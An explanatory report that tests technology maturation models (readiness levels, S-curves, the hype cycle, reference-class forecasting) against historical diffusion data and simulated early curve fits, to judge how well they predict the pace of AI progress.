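# How well technology maturation stage models predict the pace of AI progress

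## What stage models claim and what a fair test requires

A stage model describes a technology's progress as an ordered series of phases, from laboratory finding to ordinary use, usually with a typical length for each phase. Engineers use these models to decide when a component is safe to build on, and companies use them to decide when to buy. Forecasters also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that if technologies in general take decades to go from discovery to wide use, AI will too, and that its performance will level off along the way.

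The best-known stage models are technology readiness levels, S-curves and the hype cycle. They track different quantities, and some contain no dates, which matters for scoring them.

### Technology readiness levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade for how thoroughly engineers have shown that a technology works. The idea came from Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, who drew up a seven-step version in 1974, according to the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Formal definitions of the steps followed only in 1989. NASA wanted a scale because, according to *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), its research projects kept producing technology that mission managers failed to take up. The handoffs that worked were those where researchers had pushed the technology close to flight readiness, and a common scale let both sides agree on how close it was.

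NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, described them in the form that most organisations still follow, here shortened:

1. Researchers observe and report basic principles.
2. Someone formulates a concept or application.
3. Analysis and experiment give a proof of concept.
4. Components work together in a laboratory.
5. Components work in a relevant environment.
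6. A prototype system works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype works in space.
8. The actual system is complete and has passed its qualifying tests.
9. The actual system has flown successful missions.

Mankins attached a "cost to achieve" to every technology readiness level, typically highest at level 8, but gave no durations. The US Government Accountability Office notes in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that a readiness assessment does not measure a program's ability to meet its cost or schedule goals. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015), Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA and Google, and heard the complaint that a level is a "snapshot" with no information about the effort or time needed to reach the next one.

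The fact that a technology is at level 4 implies nothing about when it will reach level 9. Forecasting a date requires separate data on how long the stages take. *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) uses such data explicitly. It puts the dates when past programs reached each milestone into a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random schedules from the record to produce a range of completion dates. The forecast's predictive power comes from the record of past programs, and the scale only labels the milestones.

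Technology readiness levels give some indication of the risk of delay. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defense programs in which those with technologies at level 7 or higher at the start of system development finished practically on time, while those with less mature technologies ran 20 months late on average. This is useful to a program manager, but the study measured delay against each program's own schedule, so it doesn't show how fast technologies mature in general.

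AI poses a further problem for the scale, because the scale's levels assume that a technology that works in one setting will keep working. *RAIL* (2026), which proposes an automatic classifier of AI readiness, notes that AI systems depend on their data and behave stochastically, so a system validated in the laboratory may perform worse once deployed. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) offers an adapted scale that gives a system the level of its least mature part and allows "switchbacks", or moves to an earlier level. Switchbacks are sensible engineering, but they make a technology's progress harder to put on a timetable.

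### S-curves

An S-curve describes a quantity that grows slowly, then fast, then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

Here P(t) is the quantity at time t, and K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The growth rate b sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing. At t₀ the exponent is zero, so P is half of K.

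The rate of change shows why the curve bends:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bP\left(1 - \frac{P}{K}\right)$$

While P is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and P grows almost exponentially at rate b. As P nears K, the bracket and the growth rate both fall towards zero. A quantity at 5 percent of its ceiling still grows at 95 percent of the full rate b, so early data contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

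Economists and sociologists first used the curve heavily to study diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of US corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, state by state and district by district. This reduced each area's history to three numbers: origin (when the spread began), slope and ceiling. In a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) explained that a slope of 1.00 means adoption takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent. The formula confirms this. With a ceiling of 100 percent and a slope of b, each of those points lies 2/b years from the midpoint, because the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is almost exactly 2.

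Adoption followed a logistic curve nearly everywhere, but the starting date and ceiling varied by region. Parts of Iowa had 10 percent of their corn in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Most of the Corn Belt ended near 100 percent, while the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota stopped at 30 to 60 percent. Griliches traced most of the variation to profit, first for the seed companies and then for the farmers. He also warned that the ceiling was not constant, since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. Decades later, he remarked that time in his logistic curve was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve depends on the date and does not respond to invention or investment along the way.

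The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), sorted adopters by how early they take something up, from innovators to laggards. In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed that the chance of a remaining non-user adopting in any period is p + qF, where F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, p represents outside influence such as advertising, and q represents imitation. When p is zero, Bass's model reduces to the logistic.

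A performance S-curve uses the same formula as a diffusion curve for a different quantity, such as the speed of a chip or the accuracy of a translation system. The two are easy to confuse on a chart, but they differ in how a forecaster can set the ceiling. A diffusion forecaster always has an upper bound, because a share of users cannot exceed 100 percent. A performance forecaster usually has none and must either argue for a technical limit or estimate one from the data, which is hard to do early on.

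### The hype cycle

In 1995 the technology advisory firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle, a curve that rises to a sharp peak, falls into a trough and climbs gently to a plateau. Gartner now calls the five phases the innovation trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity.

The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle tracks what people think about a technology and how much they talk about it, not its performance or use. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) labels the axis "Visibility". *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (Gartner, 2025), the Chinese-language summary of Gartner's 2025 hype cycle for AI, gives it as expectations. Linden and Fenn attribute the curve's regularity to human attitudes, writing that "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology."

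Linden and Fenn link two stages of the cycle to adoption, which they say is often well under 5 percent of the potential market at the start of the slope and typically about 30 percent of the target audience when the plateau begins. They estimate that fast technologies cross the cycle in two to four years, normal ones in five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones in one or two decades. They class AI as long-fuse, and also as one of the "phoenix" technologies that keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. Gartner now gives three to five years as common.

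Linden and Fenn allowed so many exceptions that the sequence of phases is hard to refute. A fast technology may skip the peak and the trough. Others may split in two, be absorbed into other products, fail early or repeat the cycle. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on the volume of hype than on maturity. The expected time to the plateau is still testable, because later audits could compare it with what happened.

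### How a stage model borrows its dates

Readiness levels and the hype cycle become forecasts only when someone estimates how long each phase lasts, and those estimates come from other technologies. Using them this way is a form of reference-class forecasting, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases.

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when it is scant. The proposed remedy was to choose a class of similar cases, find its spread of outcomes, make an intuitive estimate, judge how well such estimates usually predict, and move the estimate towards the class average accordingly. In the paper's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type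 average 4,000. If the expert can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, the predictive index is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned this into a practical method for large construction projects. It retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which shows the method's appeal. The team guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team ended up taking eight years.

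A stage model applies the same reasoning to AI, often implicitly. It takes technologies, or some subset of them, as the class, places AI by its current phase, and estimates the remaining time from how long the others took. The forecast therefore depends on which technologies are in the class. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off in choosing one. A broad class gives good statistics but mixes unlike things, while a narrow class contains comparable cases but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. Electric motors, office software and free consumer websites could all defensibly be classed with AI, but there is no reason to expect the same timetable from each. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that picking the class "involves both art and science" even for projects such as railways, which have many precedents.

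The founders of reference class forecasting recognized that it is hard to apply to new technology. Kahneman and Tversky cited the time a novel product takes to reach the market as a case where a reference class is hard to identify, and Flyvbjerg had the same reservation about unfamiliar technologies. All three also acknowledged that the method will rarely predict an unprecedented outcome. Someone who thinks AI is such an outlier will therefore consider the reference class irrelevant. Kahneman and Tversky's answer to such claims was that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That argument is good across many forecasts, but weaker when the question concerns one technology and there is plenty of evidence about it.

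### Three questions about AI

The pace of AI progress can mean at least three things, and different stage models address each. Performance S-curves address how fast performance improves, on a test or in the length of task that a system can complete. Readiness levels address how soon a research result becomes a product on sale. Diffusion S-curves address how fast people and firms adopt the product. The hype cycle also amounts to a forecast of adoption because of its 30 percent threshold.

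Hybrid corn shows that a forecaster can be right about a technology's performance but wrong about when or how widely people will adopt it. Hybrids outyielded older varieties by roughly 15 to 20 percent in most areas, so projecting Iowa's yield advantage across the country would have been roughly right. Projecting Iowa's adoption dates would have been wrong by more than a decade in parts of the South. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and companies went to the largest markets first, so good seed for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Projecting Iowa's near-total uptake would also have been wrong in western Kansas, where hybrids were often unprofitable. Likewise, a model of slow uptake may describe AI adoption in offices well but still be a poor guide to what the next system can do.

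### What counts as a test

A fair test needs a forecast with a date and a measurable outcome, such as "Thirty percent of US firms will use AI by 2030", along with a definition of what counts as use. "AI is entering the trough" has neither a date nor a measurable outcome. The forecaster must also fix the technology's boundaries in advance, because someone who draws them afterwards can make almost any curve fit. On NASA's scale, a major improvement to an existing fuel cell starts again at level 1 while the old design stays at level 9. Forecasters face a similar choice about whether to start again each time a new AI method replaces an old one.

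A fair test must fit the curve to data up to some year, then compare its forecast with later data without refitting. A good match to the data used for fitting is weak evidence, because a logistic curve with three adjustable parameters can closely fit many rising series. Reference classes should also include technologies that failed or stalled. A class made up only of famous successes would have left out the 40 percent of curriculum teams that gave up.

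The forecast must also beat a baseline, a simple rule such as "the recent growth rate continues", and the test must look far enough ahead to tell the two apart. Suppose a quantity is at 5 percent of its ceiling. After one doubling time of the exponential trend, a logistic curve reaches 9.5 percent and the exponential reaches 10 percent, a gap that noise can easily hide. After four doubling times, the logistic reaches about 46 percent and the exponential 80 percent.

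Scoring should cover stated ranges as well as single best guesses. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Scoring should also give the direction of errors as much weight as their size. Flyvbjerg argued that if bad data explained errors in construction forecasts, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. But rail costs were far above forecast on average, and accuracy had not improved in 70 years, so he concluded that the forecasters were biased. The same check works on AI forecasts, provided there are enough of them, made by different people at different dates, to distinguish bias from bad luck.

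## Historical case studies: how long technologies took from discovery to wide use

Several groups of researchers have dated the milestones in the histories of past technologies, and forecasters can use these records as a reference class. Most of the technologies the researchers followed from invention to wide use took between two and five decades. The figures vary partly because technologies differ and partly because researchers choose different events as the start and end points. That choice can even change which technologies look slow.

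### From invention to a fifth of peak use

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) identifies three years in the history of each of 13 technologies, from the car to the LED lamp. Invention is the year when someone first tested a prototype in a laboratory. Market introduction is the year when the product first went on sale or, for a power source, when the first commercial plant fed the grid. "Widespread commercialisation" is the year when the number in use first reached 20 percent of its peak. The time from invention to market introduction combines the development and commercialization lags, and the time from market introduction to the 20 percent mark is the adoption lag.

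The median technology took 32 years to go from invention to the 20 percent mark. The liquid-crystal television was the fastest, at 20 years, and the car was the slowest, at 69. The periods before and after market introduction each had a median of 18 years, but both varied widely. The compact fluorescent bulb took 5 years to reach the market, while solar panels took 37. After market introduction, the video recorder took 8 years to reach the 20 percent mark and the car took 46.

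The four electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Part of that gap is due to a European restriction on burning gas for power, which held back combined-cycle gas turbines in the UK from 1975 to 1990. The turbines reached the 20 percent mark only five years after the restriction ended. Excluding those 15 years lowers the generation median to 39.5 years.

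The method may also understate how long recent technologies take to reach wide use. LED lamps made up 0.6 percent of the bulbs in UK homes in 2016 and had not reached the 20 percent mark, but they enter the sample at 24 years, the time elapsed so far. Leaving them out raises the overall median from 32 to 35.5 years. Many of the other products were still spreading, so Gross and colleagues used the latest count in place of the peak. If use keeps growing, the 20 percent mark will move to a later year.

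Other estimates are longer. Gross and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 70 years from invention to a significant market share, and of 80 to 130 years for groups of energy technologies to dominate worldwide. Agarwal and Bayus studied 30 American product innovations and found an average of 30 years from invention to commercialization and another 14 before sales took off. These figures differ partly because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as wide use. Definitions in the literature that Gross and colleagues reviewed range from 1 percent to 50 percent of the potential market.

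### The car under two definitions

Gross and colleagues start their timeline for the car in 1885, with the first vehicle powered by a combustion engine. They date market introduction to the Ford Model T in 1908 and end the timeline in 1954, when Americans had 53 million household vehicles, about 20 percent of the 258 million on the road in 2014. The 69-year span surprised them because Americans took to the car quickly in the early twentieth century. But the US fleet kept growing for decades afterwards as population and incomes rose, which raised the 20 percent threshold and made the date of reaching it later.

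*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) puts the car's formative phase, the early period in which a technology becomes ready for mass production, at 23 years in the United States. The paper's preferred start is the first model sold in series, which for the car was Benz's in 1888. Its preferred end is the year when 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology, which for American households was 1911. That is only three years after the date Gross and colleagues give for the car's market introduction. The time from invention to market also depends on the definition. It is 23 years if the market begins with the Model T and three if it begins with Benz.

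Bento and Wilson also reported the widest span that any of their indicators allowed. For the car, this runs from a steam vehicle of 1873 to 1955, when the total engine power produced reached 10 percent of its eventual level. That makes 82 years. Five technologies appear in both studies:

| Technology | Gross and colleagues: invention to 20% of peak use | Bento and Wilson: serial sales to 2.5% of potential users | Bento and Wilson: widest span |
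|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69 years (1885–1954) | 23 (1888–1911) | 82 (1873–1955) |
| Wind power | 40 (1957–1997) | 15 (1977–1992) | 115 (1887–2002) |
| Nuclear power | 39 (1941–1980) | 13 (1954–1967) | 22 (1951–1973) |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 32 (1976–2008) | 20 (1980–2000) | 27 (1973–2000) |
| Mobile phones | 29 (1970–1999) | 14 (1979–1993) | 55 (1946–2001) |

The choice of definition changes how technologies rank as well as how long each one appears to take. Nuclear power was slower than fluorescent bulbs and mobile phones by the first measure but faster than both by the second. Geography explains part of this, since Gross and colleagues studied nuclear power in France, while Bento and Wilson studied it across the rich countries of the OECD.

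Across all 16 of Bento and Wilson's technologies, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average by their preferred dates and 75 by the widest. Without the stationary steam engine, at 85 years, the average by the preferred dates is about 18. Bento and Wilson defended their choice of dates partly by showing that they correlate strongly with the other indicators (0.93 for the start and 0.95 for the end). This is weak support, because the correlations compare calendar years for technologies spread over almost three centuries, so almost any two milestones would correlate strongly. They also warned that their method is not suitable for forecasting, because calculating some of the indicators requires the technology's full history.

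### Whether small consumer products mature faster

People who expect software to spread quickly often base this view on small, cheap products, which companies can redesign and replace more often than power stations. Gross and colleagues' findings of 27 years for end-use products and 43 for generation fit this idea. Most of that gap arises before the product reaches the market. The median time from invention to market was 12 years for end-use products and 24 for generation, while the time from market to the 20 percent mark was 15 years for end-use products and 19 for generation.

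Bento and Wilson tested the same idea and could not confirm it. The mean formative phase was 20 years for their end-use technologies and 25 for their supply technologies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Technologies with units below one megawatt took slightly longer than larger ones. These results conflict with those of Gross and colleagues less than they seem to, because Bento and Wilson count from the start of serial sales, which leaves out most of the period in which Gross and colleagues saw a difference. The evidence that small products reach the market sooner is suggestive but rests on 13 cases, and there is little evidence that they spread faster afterwards.

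Nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking (an oil-refining process) are among the largest technologies in Bento and Wilson's sample, and their formative phases lasted 13, 7 and 4 years respectively. All three developed around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property. Urgent demand with a large budget can evidently shorten the early phases even for very large technologies.

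The two studies agree more closely on substitution. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years in Gross and colleagues' sample, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. Bento and Wilson found 17 years for technologies that could use existing infrastructure and 31 for those that could not. But Bento and Wilson used a lenient test, counting a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 20 percent of the time. They ran ten comparisons, so about two would pass by chance. They also used their own judgment to sort the technologies into substitutes and non-substitutes.

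According to Gross and colleagues, energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool disputed the view that energy transitions are always slow, citing nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that his fast examples were mostly substitutes for older technologies, had already matured in other markets, or offered adopters obvious benefits. If they are right, a forecaster should ask what a new technology replaces and what else has to change before people can use it.

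### From published science to patents

These studies measure from the prototype, by which time the underlying science may be old. In *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) tried to measure the step before the prototype. They took energy patents filed from 1970 to 2015 and counted the years between the publication of each scientific paper a patent cites and the patent application. The average for "clean" technologies such as renewables rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade, while the average for "dirty" technologies was about 11.

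This measures the age of the science that inventors and patent examiners cite, which is only a rough guide to how long a discovery takes to become a device. Perrons and colleagues could trace a citation in only 2.8 percent of the patents. Many inventions never get a patent, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone has built a working device. The rise from five to eight years may also partly reflect better search tools, which make old papers easier to find. Perrons and colleagues suggest that such tools help explain why patents now cite more papers. Still, nothing in their data suggests that the path from science to invention has become shorter, despite decades of calls to speed up energy innovation.

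### How long technologies spend between readiness levels

In 1999, Peisen and colleagues interviewed NASA staff about 19 aeronautical technologies and estimated how long each had spent between one technology readiness level and the next. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reprinted the data. For the 12 technologies that went from level 1 to level 9, adding up the reprinted figures gives a mean of about 16 years and a median of about 14. The quickest, the Surface Movement Advisor, took 3.4 years. The slowest, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took 47 years, 22 of them between levels 5 and 6.

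These figures measure the time to a successful mission, which may be the technology's only use, so they don't show how long adoption took. They also depend on the memories of the people interviewed, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed the figures when interviewees could not recall a date. One technology, a set of graphite-fiber bushings, has exactly 1.9 years for each of its eight moves, which looks like a total divided by eight.

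El-Khoury and Kenley used the data to estimate how uncertain the time left to reach level 9 is at each level. The standard deviation is more than 10 years for a technology at any level up to 5, and 5.6 years at level 6. The tiltrotor accounts for much of the early uncertainty, and without it the standard deviation for the whole progression falls from about 11 years to about 6. El-Khoury and Kenley also had a much larger set of 582 US Army technologies, but it contains planned dates, which tend to slip in defense programs.

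Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured that slippage for 28 NASA programs. They compared each program's first schedule estimate with its final duration and grouped the programs by the average readiness of their technologies at the start. Programs that started at level 4 overran by 78 percent on average. The overrun fell to 57 percent at level 5, 20 percent at level 6, 19 percent at level 7 and 7 percent at level 8. The curve they fitted to these averages is

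$$\text{slippage} = 8.29\,e^{-0.56 \times \text{TRL}}$$

so each additional level cuts the expected overrun by about 43 percent. With only about six programs per level, the exact numbers are shaky. At every level, including 4, at least one program also finished almost on time.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that technologies arrived in a country an average of 45 years after their invention, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The paper calls this delay the adoption lag, but it ends when a country starts to use a technology, whether or not use is wide.

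Few countries recorded when they first used a steamship or a telephone, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In a simplified form, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, set out when they updated the work, the model is

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the arrival lag. The term β₁ sets the country's general level of use and β₂ a steady trend. The last term bends the curve by adding β₃/(t − τ − D) to the growth rate, which is five times as much 10 years after arrival as 50 years after. So the more steeply a country's use is still climbing, the more recently the technology probably arrived there.

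The working draft of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), applies the method to steam and motor ships, dating their invention to a steamboat patent of 1788. The fitted arrival dates are 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 for Argentina (80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years). The method often fails, though. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, Comin and Hobijn discarded 394 because the fitted arrival date was more than ten years before the technology's invention. Some countries had noisy data, and others had none from the early years, when the curve bends most.

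Fink and colleagues, economists writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. This average combines rich and poor countries, so it is a poor guide to the leading economies, which usually adopted first. In the middle 80 percent of countries, cars took 12 to 66 years, and the personal computer, invented in 1973, took 11 to 17 years.

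Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies in the wider data also depart from the S-shaped logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. A count of adopters doesn't change when a farmer who already owns a tractor buys three more. Intensity matters for any technology that people can use a little or a lot.

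### Whether the lags are getting shorter

If lags shrink over time, an average over two centuries will overestimate the lag for new technologies. The evidence that arrival lags have shrunk looks solid. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, technologies invented ten years later had arrival lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and the slope was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1 percent with each later year of invention, which halves it roughly every 62 years. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* plots these lags by year of invention, with generative AI as the latest entry.

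The much faster decline in lags that Fink and colleagues report for inventions after 1990, 5.7 percent a year, is less convincing. It rests on three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G. Their lags are measured from commercial launch, whereas solar power's is measured from a laboratory cell, so the mobile lags leave out all the years of development. The data count people living within a network's coverage, whether or not they use it. The records also end in 2023, so any country with a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, which launched in 2009, is missing.

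Evidence for the earlier phases is inconclusive or suggests that they have lengthened. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Among the studies of consumer products they cite, some found no acceleration, while Golder and Tellis found that products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner. In Gross and colleagues' data, newer products matured faster, but their peak rule favors newer products. Together with the lengthening gap between papers and patents, these findings suggest that technologies now spread faster once finished, but do not clearly take less time to finish.

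### Start dates chosen in hindsight

Historians can identify the prototype that mattered only after a technology succeeds. Gross and colleagues start solar power in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell, and count 55 years to wide use. But physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and counting from then would give about 130 years.

Wind power has an even wider range of possible start dates. Bento and Wilson trace the first wind turbine to 1887, Gross and colleagues start in 1957, and Fink and colleagues start in 1978 with a multi-megawatt turbine in Denmark. Fink and colleagues' average arrival lag for wind is 23 years. Because their method infers the year of arrival and then subtracts the year of invention, starting in 1887 would add 91 years to that lag. They also date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype, although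 Bento and Wilson list an electric tricycle from 1891.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of start date. Counting the 32-year median from the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, gives 1990. Counting it from the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, gives 2049. Both start dates are defensible, so a forecaster can't determine from the historical average alone whether AI is decades late or decades early.

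### The missing failures

Almost every technology in these samples succeeded, so conclusions drawn from them are subject to survivorship bias. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had entered wide use. Bento and Wilson studied 16 technologies that had all reached the mass market, and recommended that others study innovations that failed. The NASA data contain only technologies that reached level 6 or 9.

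An average that leaves out failures describes only how long the successful technologies took, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will succeed. Suppose that of ten inventions made in the same year, five reach wide use after 20 years, three after 60 and two never. A historian who surveys only the inventions in wide use after 40 years will report an average lag of 20 years. A 20-year forecast would be wrong for half of the ten.

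Leaving out unfinished technologies makes history look faster than it was, because slow technologies are more likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data. For example, someone surveying technologies in 1970 would have found that wind power had no series production after 83 years, and might well have left it out as a failure. Bento and Wilson give a similar gap for electric bicycles, from a prototype in 1891 to serial production in 1970.

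Correcting for survivorship bias would lengthen the historical averages, so the bias is no reason to expect new technologies to take less time than those averages. It matters less for a technology that already has a large market, because the risk of never reaching one is gone and only the time it needs to spread further is uncertain.

### How little an average lag predicts

Even if the dates were beyond dispute, the averages would make poor forecasts because the lags vary so much. Predicting the 32-year average for each of Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies would have missed by more than five years in nine cases, and by 37 years for the car. That is a generous test, since the average comes from the same 13 technologies. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the mean arrival lag is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. A few very long lags pull the mean above the median, as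 in the NASA data.

A narrower reference class might help, as Kahneman and Tversky's advice on choosing one implies. Comin and Hobijn's breakdown of the variation in adoption lags shows the limits of this approach. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation, differences between countries for 18 percent, and the two jointly for 11 percent, leaving 17 percent unexplained. A technology's record in the first several countries it reaches is therefore a good guide to when it will reach the next. But a forecaster trying to predict a new technology's first decades has no such record, because the technology's own effect can be measured only after it has spread.

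## Simulations: what happens when an S-curve is fitted early

Because average lags predict so little, many forecasters instead fit an S-curve to a new technology's own early record and extend it. It can take decades to find out whether such a forecast was right, but simulation avoids the wait. A researcher chooses a ceiling, a growth rate and an inflection point, generates noisy data from that curve, fits a new curve to only the early data and compares the result with the true values. In most of these experiments, the fitted ceiling is too low and the inflection point too early, even though the data come from an S-curve.

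### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Take two logistic curves that both grow at 0.3 a year. One has a ceiling of 10,000 and reaches its inflection point at year 0. The other has a ceiling of 4,000 and reaches its inflection point three years earlier.

| Year | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 25 | 24 |
| −15 | 110 | 106 |
| −9.8 | 502 | 460 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 2,844 |
| 10 | 9,526 | 3,921 |

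At year −9.8, the higher curve has reached 5 percent of its ceiling and the two curves differ by only 8 percent. Year-to-year noise of about 10 percent would hide that difference. Ten years later, the higher curve is almost 1.8 times as high as the lower one.

The two look alike because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential:

$$P(t) \approx K e^{-b t_0} \, e^{bt}$$

A forecaster can estimate the growth rate b from early data because b has its own term. The ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ appear only in the combination K e^(−b t₀), so any pair that gives the same combination gives nearly the same early curve. The combination equals 10,000 for the higher curve and about 9,840 for the lower one. A lower ceiling with an earlier inflection point can fit the data almost equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem.

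The two curves differ only by a slight slowdown in growth. At year −9.8, the higher curve is growing at 0.285 a year and the lower one at 0.266. But 10 percent noise in each of two successive observations typically shifts the apparent growth between them by about 0.14, seven times the difference between the curves' growth rates.

Biologists face the same problem with growing populations of cells. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* simulated 22 measurements from the first five days of growth of a ball of cells, and could establish only that its final size must exceed the sizes already observed. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle phases gave tight estimates of the growth rate and starting size but left an extremely wide range of possible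 ceilings.

### How large the error is

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured how the error shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible. Each simulated series had 50 yearly observations from the higher curve in the example, with noise of about 10 percent on the early values. Wagenvoort cut the series off at points between 1 and 95 percent of the ceiling and ran 10,000 simulations for each cutoff.

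The main fitting method uses the Fisher–Pry transformation, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line:

$$f_t = -\ln\left(\frac{K}{P_t} - 1\right) = b(t - t_0)$$

The line's slope is the growth rate, and it crosses zero at the inflection point. Since the transformation needs the ceiling, which a forecaster doesn't have, the method searches for it:

1. Pick a trial ceiling above the highest observation.
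2. Transform every observation using that ceiling.
3. Fit a straight line to the transformed points by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between points and line.
4. Repeat with other ceilings and keep the one that leaves the smallest sum.

The transformed points bend upwards if the trial ceiling is too low and downwards if it is too high, but early in the curve the bend is tiny. For the curve with a true ceiling of 10,000, the points rise by 3.14 between years −20 and −9.8 when the trial ceiling is 4,000, and by 3.06 when it is correct. The difference of 0.08 is smaller than the noise on a single point, which is 0.1 on this scale.

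Wagenvoort also fitted the data by nonlinear least squares, a standard method that skips the transformation and minimises the squared gaps in the original units. With data up to 5 percent of the ceiling, the two methods gave these results:

| | Fisher–Pry fit | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Median fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the true one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Range of the middle half of fitted ceilings | 0.2 to 0.55 | 0.2 to 20 |
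| Median fitted inflection point | 3 years early | 1 year early |

The typical Fisher–Pry fit is therefore almost exactly the 4,000 curve in the example. A forecaster who trusted it would think the technology was about 13 percent of the way to its ceiling, when it was actually 5 percent of the way. The forecast would follow the real curve to about 20 percent of the true ceiling and then fall increasingly short.

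Nonlinear least squares has a better median, but its middle range is more than 50 times as wide, which matters because a real forecaster has only one data series and so gets only one estimate. The method assumes that errors have the same absolute size, whereas in these data they grow with the technology. The last and largest observations therefore dominate the fit, and a little noise in them can change the estimated ceiling enormously. A few runs gave ceilings as much as 50 times too high, so the average forecast was far too high while the median forecast was too low.

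In the main simulations, the bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve. It ended earlier in some variants in the thesis's appendices. When Wagenvoort kept the starting year fixed and added observations one at a time, the bias was gone once the data covered about 25 percent of the curve. With the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve whose inflection point comes at 37 percent of the ceiling, it was gone at about 20 percent.

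Collecting more early data helps little. A hundred observations ending at 5 percent of the ceiling give less scattered estimates than fifty, but they still contain almost no information about where growth will stop. Fifty observations that reach 20 percent are more useful. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) also found, in a small numerical experiment, that a few points spread along the curve worked better than many at one end.

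### Why the growth rate comes out right

In the same fits, the median estimate of the growth rate was within 1 percent of the true value at every cutoff. Every early observation helps determine the growth rate, because the growth rate is the slope of the transformed line. A wrong ceiling barely changes that slope. In the example above, using 4,000 instead of 10,000 raises the average slope over the last ten years only from 0.300 to 0.308.

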